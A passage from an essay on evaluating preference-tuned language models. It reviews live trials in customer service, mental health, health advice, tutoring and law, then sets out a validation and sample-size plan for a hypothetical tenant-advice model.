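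The card-delivery tests also provide some support for offline evaluation. Among the versions that the bank tried on customers, those in which model judges found fewer failures tended to have higher satisfaction and self-service. The team had calibrated the judges against labels from three specialists. However, it used the judges' scores to discard unpromising versions, and customers might have liked some of them. The versions also differed greatly in what they could do. When Stoianov and colleagues compared systems with the same tools, a calibrated judge preferred the version that closed fewer conversations.

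### What satisfaction and handling time leave out

Handling time measures what a customer costs the company in staff time. It falls when the assistant solves the problem, but also when the assistant makes it hard to reach a person. It excludes the customer's own time, such as time spent looking for an order number or waiting at home for a delivery that doesn't arrive. In Stoianov and colleagues' larger test, the number of messages per conversation fell by almost half, which could mean that customers got their answers sooner or that they gave up.

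Repeat contact only partly distinguishes these possibilities, because a customer who doesn't return may have had the problem solved, or may have gone to another shop, disputed the payment with the bank or given up. In the same test, about 12% of customers in each group asked for a human, so the new system's extra closures can't have come simply from fewer people asking for one.

Customers usually receive a satisfaction survey before they know whether their problem was solved, so an assistant that falsely promises a door will arrive by Friday could still get five stars. Customers also can't rate errors they don't notice. Someone given the wrong deadline for a referral bonus may leave satisfied and discover the mistake weeks later, so assessors' checks remain useful even when customers are surveyed.

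Other live tests measure sales. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) describes a two-week test in which a tuned eight-billion-parameter model increased the value of sales by 5.07% compared with DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. Total conversation turns also rose by 2.54%. Extra turns may suggest interest in a shop's products, but they are a nuisance for someone trying to return a broken item. The two models differed in more than tuning, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

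The same problem affects one of the larger reported improvements in support. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a test at ByteDance of a system that learned from expert conversations and then from reinforcement learning with written rubrics. The team split users equally between this system and the model already in use. On average, issue resolution improved by 23.67%, and transfers to staff fell by 6.6%. These results are more convincing than the system's high offline score for dialogue quality, because that score came from the same proprietary model from which the team had built its best version. But the two systems came from different training pipelines, so the test measures the effect of the whole pipeline and can't isolate any one stage.

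### The same chatbots with and without DPO

The most direct live test of preference tuning comes from mental-health support. Zhu and colleagues, who built the simulated users of the Ash chatbot described earlier, also compared three chatbot models with versions of the same models that had received DPO. The training data came from simulated conversations with faulty replies, and the aim was to make such faults less common. GPT-5 then counted the share of the chatbots' messages to real users that had a problem, such as a lack of empathy:

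| Chatbot based on | Before DPO | After DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2.71% | 3.56% | 0.001 |
| Llama | 2.32% | 2.64% | 0.178 |
| GPT | 1.54% | 1.42% | 0.511 |

DPO increased the Qwen chatbot's share of faulty messages, which it was supposed to reduce, by nearly a third. The differences for the other two chatbots were small enough to be due to chance. This comparison avoids the main weakness of most A/B tests because it changes the tuning but keeps the same underlying model.

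The outcome measure is less reliable than the design. A person checked GPT-5's work on 100 conversations and agreed with only 45.2% of the problems it had flagged. Such errors would affect both versions, so they don't necessarily create a difference, but DPO may have changed the replies in a way that GPT-5 flags and users don't mind. The p-values may also be too low if the test treated messages from the same person as independent. The trial tested only one way of making preference pairs, so it doesn't show that DPO generally harms mental-health chatbots.

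The test is also useful for judging simulated users. In simulation, all three chatbots became significantly worse after DPO. Zhu and colleagues say the direction of the change matched real conversations for every model, but the GPT chatbot's rate fell slightly with real users. The simulated results were a sound reason not to release the Qwen version, but they overstated the case against the GPT one. The company would still have been right to doubt both tuned models before offering them to people in distress.

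### Health advice in people's hands

In medicine, trials with members of the public show that a model's accuracy on its own may be a poor guide to how much it helps people. The Oxford study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, in which simulated users did better than real ones, also tested the models alone. The team preregistered the study, meaning it published its plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose a favourable outcome afterwards.

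In one randomised trial, participants read a description of an illness and had to say which conditions might explain it and what kind of care to seek. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. When given the full description directly, the models on average identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right kind of care in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

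A panel of doctors reading the models' own answers would have seen the 94.9% result but not the loss that occurred in conversation, where people left out symptoms and sometimes didn't follow a correct suggestion. Preference tuning might help with the first problem if it taught a model to ask better questions, but the trial used general-purpose chatbots and didn't compare tuned and untuned versions. The participants were also describing invented illnesses, and someone with real chest pain may describe it more carefully or may be too frightened to do so.

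Trials can measure whether patients get better. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, to a chatbot called Therabot or to a waiting list. The developers had fine-tuned Therabot on therapeutic conversations written with experts. Among participants with depression, depression scores had fallen after four weeks by an average of 6.1 points for those who used Therabot and 2.6 points for those on the waiting list.

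The Therabot trial is fourth-level evidence that having Therabot was better than having no new treatment, but it doesn't show whether the fine-tuning mattered. An untuned chatbot with a good prompt might have done as well, and some of the benefit may have come from having something to talk to every day or from expecting to improve. A trial that gave the control group a second chatbot instead of putting them on a waiting list could have separated these explanations.

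### Learning with a tutor, and without it

Education has some of the best outcome measures, because students can take an exam without the AI. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a positive result from a preregistered trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 mathematics classrooms. Teachers in the treatment group were asked to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks.

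Mathematics scores were 0.258 standard deviations higher in the classrooms assigned to Gemini (p = 0.029), enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. This intention-to-treat analysis compared students by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the tool. If it had compared only the students who used Gemini with the control group, a difference in scores could have come from those students' motivation rather than from the tutor.

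The result is less certain than it would be if the 1,763 students' results were independent, because students in the same classroom share a teacher. The trial had 24 classrooms in each group, and 1,637 students contributed to the final measurement, according to the AEA RCT Registry, where researchers record trials in economics. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations, which ranges from a trivial gain to a very large one.

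*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that the students came from 12 schools in Port Loko District, so the result may not apply elsewhere. The treatment also combined a model, a tutoring feature, computers and a teacher who planned lessons around them, so the result can't be attributed to any one of these, let alone to the model's preference tuning.

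An earlier experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, found that practising with AI can lead to worse exam results. The researchers randomly assigned the classes of nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students to practise mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version designed for tutoring, or only their usual materials. The students then took an exam without AI.

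| Group | Practice scores compared with usual materials | Exam scores compared with usual materials |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | About the same |

Many students had used the ordinary chatbot to get answers. The tutoring version had instructions to give hints instead, along with teachers' notes on the solution and common mistakes. This version removed most of the harm, but students who used it still learned no more than those without AI, despite more than doubling their practice scores. Practice scores were a surrogate outcome for learning, and with the ordinary chatbot they rose while learning fell.

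Both versions used GPT-4, so the experiment isolates the effect of the instructions and notes. Comparing an SFT tutor with a DPO tutor in the same design would isolate the effect of preference tuning.

### Lawyers' work and clients' cases

Randomised trials in law have mostly measured the work of law students. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2023) gave students four legal tasks, with or without GPT-4. GPT-4 made them much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently.

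Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) tested newer tools on six tasks in *AI-Powered Lawyering*. Their 127 law students used OpenAI's o1-preview, a legal research tool called Vincent AI, or no AI. Both tools improved the quality and speed of the work. On the tasks with significant gains, productivity rose by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and by 38% to 115% with Vincent AI. But students using o1-preview also produced more invented material than those with no AI, while those using Vincent AI produced about the same amount.

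Vincent AI retrieves legal sources before answering, which may explain why it led to fewer fabrications than o1-preview. The two products also differ in other ways, including their underlying models, so the trial can't show whether retrieval caused the difference. It also doesn't test the effect of preference tuning, because no group used the same tool without that tuning.

These trials measure whether AI helps someone with legal training write a better document. They don't track what happens to clients whose lawyers use the tool, and their results don't carry over to people who represent themselves. A law student can catch a citation to a nonexistent case that a tenant without a lawyer might include in a court filing. Schneiders and colleagues' experiments did involve members of the public, but they measured willingness to act on legal advice, and no participant was at risk of losing a home.

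## What a credible validation would need

Many of the weak validations discussed so far were weak before anyone collected results, because the team had already decided to score the model by the same rule used to create its training pairs, or to use two colleagues as raters. A team that wants to make stronger claims has to plan the test alongside the training.

A hypothetical legal aid charity in a US city wants a model to answer questions from tenants who have received an eviction notice from the court. The model should explain what the notice means, when and how to respond, and where to get free help. The charity first trains an open model on its lawyers' past replies. Two of its housing lawyers then compare pairs of draft replies, usually preferring the one with clearer next steps, and the team uses 4,000 of these comparisons for DPO. Tenants have seven days to file a response with the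 court, and those who miss the deadline usually lose the case without a hearing.

### The claim, the people and the comparison

The team should first write down the sentence it hopes to publish. "Tenants who get the tuned model's replies are more likely to respond to the court on time" is a fourth-level claim (recipients fare better), and it specifies who should benefit and how. A vaguer claim, such as "better aligned with tenants", would let the team choose whichever meaning the results supported. The level of the claim also determines whom to recruit, since a study that asks only lawyers can't provide evidence about tenants.

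The next step is to list the people the replies affect. Tenants are the recipients, but a tenant who reads little English may need something different from one who has been to court before. A landlord loses time and money if a reply encourages a groundless defence, and court clerks have to deal with the wrong forms. The charity is the operator and may want fewer phone calls. People who have been through an eviction case should help choose the criteria, because lawyers may not think to check that a reply tells tenants whether they need to miss work for a hearing.

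Then the team chooses comparators. To attribute any improvement to the preference comparisons, it should test the DPO model against the same SFT model trained further, for equally long, on the preferred replies alone. It should run the other controls, for length and shuffled labels, offline. Both models need the same prompt, access to court rules and generation settings. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that shows how much settings can matter. Researchers gave GPT-4o four emergency cases 250 times each at five "temperatures", a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. When physical examination findings were included, its accuracy on the leading diagnosis fell from 100% at the lowest temperature to 89.4% at the highest.

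The charity also needs to compare the tuned model with its present leaflet and with a current general-purpose model given a good prompt. If either works as well as the tuned model, the charity has no reason to maintain a model of its own.

### Keeping the test separate from the training

A landlord may send the same notice to forty households, so a random split of old questions could put nearly identical ones in both the training data and the test. The team should test on questions that arrived after it finished collecting training data, and remove any question about a notice that also appears in that data.

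A credible validation should also keep the training criteria out of the test. If the two lawyers who chose the preferred replies also score the test, a win shows only that the model learned their preferences. Other people should write the test's criteria, based on the court's rules and the consultation with tenants, before they see any replies. Any model used to write or label the pairs shouldn't write the reference answers or judge the results, and neither should closely related models, which may make the same mistakes.

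Some parts of a reply, such as the deadline, the form and the court's address, have one correct answer. For each test question, two outside lawyers should work out these answers independently, and a third should settle disagreements. This would have caught many of the errors that Lu and colleagues found in a standard Chinese legal test. Each reference answer should carry a date, because a change in court rules can make it wrong. Tone and phrasing don't need reference answers.

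Before using a model judge to score thousands of replies, the team has to compare the judge's scores with human labels on replies from the models being tested, to correct the win rate for the judge's errors. At Nubank, Gupta and colleagues had three analysts label between 90 and 888 examples for each of five judges. The researchers used 70% of the labels to improve the judges' instructions and kept 30% for a final test. They write that a few hundred good labels are enough to build an effective judge.

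Measuring the judge's accuracy can take more labels. One of the bank's judges, which checked how the assistant verified customers' input, was 88.89% accurate on a final test of only about 27 examples. That means it got about 24 right, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 96%. Always choosing the more common label would have scored 78%. A team needs about 540 test labels to measure an accuracy of about 85% to within 3 percentage points.

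### Lawyers check the law, tenants show what they understood

Housing lawyers who practise in the same state should rate legal correctness. They should have no other role in the project and should not know which model wrote each reply. Dividing the replies among ten lawyers, with some overlap, is better than having two rate them all.

The team should count separately any error that could make a tenant miss the deadline or lose a valid defence, because replies can average 4.6 out of 5 and still include several such errors. If lawyers check 300 replies and find none, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, by a common rule that divides 3 by the number of cases. At that rate, a charity that answers 3,000 tenants a year would mislead about 30 of them.

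Lawyers can't establish whether tenants understand the replies. For that, the team could recruit local renters, including some who have faced eviction, and show each of them a notice and one reply on a phone. With the reply still on the screen, as it would be at home, they would explain in their own words:

- what they have to do
- the last day on which they can do it
- where they have to send or take the form
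- what will happen if they do nothing.

Two people who don't know which model wrote the reply then mark these explanations against a key that the outside lawyers wrote. The key should be based on the law rather than on the reply, so that a reader who correctly understands wrong advice doesn't get full marks.

Suppose a tenant receives the notice on Thursday 4 June, and the reply correctly gives seven days to respond. A tenant who counts only working days will plan to file on Monday 15 June, four days late. A lawyer could rate that reply accurate and the tenant could rate it clear, but the comprehension test would reveal the misunderstanding. The charity could then fix it by having the model give the deadline as a date.

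These renters are stand-ins, since none of them is about to lose a home over this notice. A third-level claim (recipients judge the output better) needs ratings from tenants with live cases who have received replies to their own questions. These tenants should join only after the lawyers' ratings show that the replies are safe enough to send. The charity should ask them to rate the replies again when their cases end, because by then they will know whether the advice left anything out.

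### An outcome, and the harm that might come with it

For the fourth level, a computer assigns each household at random to one of the two models when its first question arrives. Assigning households rather than individuals stops two people in the same flat from getting different advice. Waiting for a question excludes people who never use the service, who would dilute the difference between the groups and make a larger trial necessary.

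The main outcome is whether the tenant files a valid response on time. The team can get this from court records, even for tenants who stop answering messages. But a timely response is a surrogate outcome, because a tenant can file one and still be evicted. After six months, the team should therefore find out whether the household is still in its home, how much rent it owes and whether there is an eviction judgment against it. Moving out isn't always a bad result, since some tenants would rather have two months and help with a deposit than win a case against a landlord they want to leave. The people consulted at the start should therefore help decide which outcomes count as good.

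The team should look for harm as deliberately as it looks for benefit. A clear, confident reply might persuade a tenant to withhold rent or skip a free appointment with a lawyer. Outside lawyers should review every lost case without knowing which model the tenant used, and judge whether the model's reply contributed to the loss. An independent committee should see the results as they come in and have the power to stop the trial.

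For safety, staff would check the deadline and form in every reply before sending it. This would also reduce the difference between the models, so the result would apply to a model used with human checking. The team should record each correction, since the charity may later be tempted to drop the check to save money.

### How many comparisons and how many tenants

Researchers usually plan for 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the study has an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true difference is as large as they assumed, and a 5% chance of one if there is no difference. For a win rate of $p$, the number of independent comparisons needed is approximately:

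$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{(p - 0.5)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For an outcome that rises from a share $p_1$ in one group to $p_2$ in the other, the number of people needed in each group is:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

| What the team wants to detect | Number needed |
|---|---|
| A win rate of 70% rather than 50% | About 50 comparisons |
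| A win rate of 60% rather than 50% | About 200 comparisons |
| A win rate of 55% rather than 50% | About 780 comparisons |
| A rise in on-time responses from 60% to 70% | About 350 people per group |
| A rise from 60% to 65% | About 1,470 people per group |
| A rise from 60% to 62% | About 9,300 people per group |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number needed. The win-rate figures are lower than those from Lee's planning rule, which aims for 90% power. The win-rate figures also assume independent comparisons, so the team would need more judgments if several lawyers rated the same pairs.

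Published trials are usually much smaller than the tenant trial would have to be. Ko and colleagues reviewed 74 reports of randomised trials of generative AI in medicine and found a median of 100 participants. A trial of that size, with 50 people in each group and a 60% rate in one group, has 80% power only if the true rate in the other is about 84%. Few changes in a model's wording could have an effect that large. Small trials can still be adequate for other outcomes, such as the time a doctor takes to write a note.

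The trial could miss harm to a subgroup. If a fifth of the tenants mainly read Spanish, there would be about 295 of them in each group, and the margin of error for the difference in their on-time response rates would be about 8 percentage points. The tuned model could make these tenants 5 points less likely to respond on time without the trial detecting it. The charity could recruit more Spanish-speaking tenants, and it should at least publish the confidence interval rather than report that it found no evidence of harm.

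### Registration and data

Before the first tenant joins, the team should register the main outcome, the subgroups, the sample size, the analysis and the rule for stopping early. If it instead tested ten unrelated outcomes, each at the 5% level, it would have a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference between two identical models. Registration also makes it harder to leave a disappointing trial unpublished.

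Afterwards, other researchers need the preference pairs, the prompts, the model, the instructions to raters and each rater's individual scores. Tenants' messages contain names, addresses and debts, so the team can't post them online as they are. It could publish redacted examples and let approved researchers see the rest under an agreement.

### The minimum for each claim

The table lists the minimum evidence needed to support each level of claim. If a team also wants to attribute its results to preference tuning, it has to compare the tuned model at every level with one that differs only in the tuning.

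| Claim level | Minimum evidence | In the tenant example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The output fits the training preferences | Unseen prompts, scored by the criteria behind the labels | The two lawyers' criteria, applied to new questions |
| 2. Experts judge it better | Independent, blinded experts, with their agreement and any serious errors reported | Outside housing lawyers compare about 780 pairs of replies, enough to detect a 55% win rate |
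| 3. Recipients judge it better | Recipients' ratings of replies to their own requests, plus an expert check that the replies are correct | Tenants with live cases rate the replies they received, and show that they understood them |
| 4. Recipients fare better | Random assignment, a registered outcome that matters to recipients, and a count of harms | About 1,470 tenants per group, followed through court records and contacted after six months |

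### What reporting guidelines require

In medicine, several reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a paper must disclose, already cover parts of this plan. Which guideline applies depends on the kind of study.

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers the development, tuning and evaluation of language models in healthcare. *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025) covers studies that put questions to a chatbot and assess its advice. DECIDE-AI is for early clinical studies of decision-support systems. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, it focuses on clinical utility, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. CONSORT-AI, published in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving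 artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020), is for randomised trials. The newest guideline is *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026).

| Guideline | Items most relevant to a preference-tuned model |
|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM | The tuning method and its goals; who or what labelled the data; assessors' qualifications and agreement |
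| CHART | The standard for a correct answer; who the evaluators were and whether they were blinded; patient involvement; the reason for the sample size; harmful answers |
| DECIDE-AI | The intended patients and users; the expected effect on patients; the protocol and registration |
| CONSORT-AI | The version of the system; how people used its output; errors and how the team found them; access to the system or its code |
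| REFINE | Prompts; generation settings; overlap between test questions and training data; monitoring for failures |

TRIPOD-LLM fits preference tuning most closely and gives DPO as an example of a method to report. But its items on registration and on patient and public involvement apply only to studies that evaluate a model in a healthcare setting. A laboratory team could therefore tune a model to advise patients and follow the checklist without stating whether it had consulted any patients. CHART includes patient involvement but excludes randomised trials and studies that follow patients over time.

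Mese and colleagues recommend that a trial of a language model use CONSORT-AI for the trial's design and REFINE for the model. REFINE may need adjusting for work such as advising patients, because about two-thirds of its developers specialise in AI for radiology and the group released it without formal testing by outside users. CONSORT, the general guideline for randomised trials, has also changed. ECRIN's *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025), a summary from a European research network, lists new items that include data sharing and patient and public involvement.

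None of these checklists guarantees a good study. A paper could satisfy the items on evaluators, blinding and patient involvement by reporting that two of its authors rated 20 answers, knew which model wrote each one, and consulted no patients. The CHART Collaborative notes that its checklist isn't a tool for appraising quality, and that no such tool exists for studies of chatbot health advice. Disclosure still lets readers see when the evidence is weak.

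Many researchers don't follow the reporting guidelines. *Retrieval-to-abstraction LLM-assisted literature synthesis* cites an evaluation of 65 AI trials, 10 of which referred to CONSORT-AI. Only three journals required it. Among the 74 reports that Ko and colleagues examined, 9 cited CONSORT-AI, 17 fully reported the version of the system, and none fully reported how the team handled poor-quality input. The scoring was strict, because an item counted only if the report met every part of it. The reports that cited CONSORT-AI covered 64.0% of the applicable items, compared with 46.6% for the others, but this may be because careful teams are more likely to cite it.

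The CONSORT-AI checklist doesn't fully cover language models. It dates from 2020, when medical AI mostly analysed data such as scans, whose quality is easier to define than that of a patient's typed question. It has no item for the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Ko and colleagues found that existing guidelines for generative AI weren't written for randomised trials, and they propose extending CONSORT-AI to fill the gap.

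One of their findings is especially relevant to tenants. All 23 reports on tools for clinicians fully explained how the output contributed to decisions, but only 6 of 38 reports on tools for patients and the public did. A reader of the other 32 may not be able to tell how people were told to interpret the advice, or what they did with it.

The guidelines above are all medical. The EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines for health research, has a list called *Reporting guidelines under development for clinical trials*. It includes projects on social work and on digital education about health, but nothing specifically for generative AI, legal advice, school teaching or customer service. Those fields may still have rules of their own that a health catalogue wouldn't include. A team in any of them can use most of the medical items with few changes. The charity would replace "patient"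 with "tenant" and "clinical guideline" with "court rules". Teams outside medicine can also register their trials. The tutoring trial in Sierra Leone, for example, appeared in a registry for economics experiments.

### Cost, speed and access to recipients

The most obvious objection is cost. Tam and colleagues describe human evaluation as cumbersome and time-consuming, although they expect it to remain the standard for healthcare. But the steps vary greatly in price, and a team can stop as soon as one goes badly. If a lawyer needs six minutes to compare two replies, 780 comparisons take 78 hours, which many funded projects can afford. The trial costs much more, but the charity already receives the questions, and the court already records the responses. The charity would need to run the trial only if the tuned model had beaten further SFT, satisfied the lawyers and passed the comprehension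 test.

Some of the work can also be reused. When Gupta and colleagues moved Nubank's card-delivery assistant from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, they already had judges to compare the two versions. GPT-5 tended to reply before looking up the customer's details, and adding one instruction to the prompt fixed this. The GPT-5 version then did better on every measure except conciseness. The tenant charity could likewise keep its questions, references and comprehension test for the next model.

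The trial's length is a harder problem. If 300 eligible households contact the charity each month, enrolling 2,940 would take about ten months, and follow-up would take another six. By then, better models will be available. Some suppliers also keep changing their products, and Ko and colleagues point out that even the name "GPT-4" covers several versions with different performance. A team that tunes an open model can at least keep its own copy unchanged until the trial ends.

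An old model's result can also remain useful if it concerns the training method. A finding that this particular model helps tenants may not apply to its successor. But if the trial shows that preference tuning on lawyers' comparisons adds something to SFT, the team can check that on a newer model with a smaller study. The charity could shorten the trial by working with legal aid services in other cities, if it adapted the replies to local law, or by publishing the results on court deadlines before the six-month follow-up is complete.

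The charity could also replace the model mid-trial, but this would make the result harder to interpret. *New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released* reports that opinions were mixed on this question during the development of DECIDE-AI. If the charity does replace the model, it should update both groups' models on the same day, keep assigning tenants at random, and report the results before and after the change separately. Otherwise a change in the courts or the season could be mistaken for an effect of the new model.

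The ethical objection is that people who may lose their homes shouldn't be test subjects. It would be wrong to give half of them advice the charity believed was worse. But if the charity doesn't know which model is better, using the new one for everyone is also an experiment, and it can't show which model is better. The tenants should know that they are in a study and that AI drafts the replies, and they should be able to refuse and still get help. The charity could also begin with a small share of households, much as Nubank first gave each new version 1% of its traffic.

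A university laboratory without tenants to ask can work with an organisation that has them, as medical researchers do with hospitals. *Evaluating interactions of patients with large language models for medical information*, for example, followed TRIPOD-LLM and was part of a registered study of patients using language models. A German university's ethics board had approved the study. Such partnerships take time to arrange, and an organisation that wants the product to succeed may not be neutral, which is another reason to register the analysis first.

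### When a methods paper can stop earlier

Researchers who develop training methods could reply that none of this is their job. They need to show that a better loss function teaches a model the preferences in the data, and a different team can test whether those preferences are good for tenants. This division of labour is reasonable. If every methods paper needed a trial with 2,940 people, only large companies could publish one, and most ideas that a cheap offline test can rule out would never be tested.

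The paper then has to limit its claim in the parts people read, including the title and abstract. The charity's team could write, "Training on two housing lawyers' comparisons increased the share of replies with a clear next step, compared with further supervised fine-tuning." That result is useful, and first-level evidence is enough to support it. "Our model is aligned with tenants' needs" would be unsupported, even if the team admitted near the end of the paper that no tenant had seen a reply. Scarlatos and colleagues were frank about having no real students, but their title refers to student learning outcomes, and many more people will see it than will read the limitations.

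If the team also plans to release the model to the public, it would first need outside lawyers to check the replies for serious errors, even if its only published claim is that the new loss function worked. Careful wording in the paper won't help a tenant who finds the model online with six days left to respond, because the tenant won't have read the paper.
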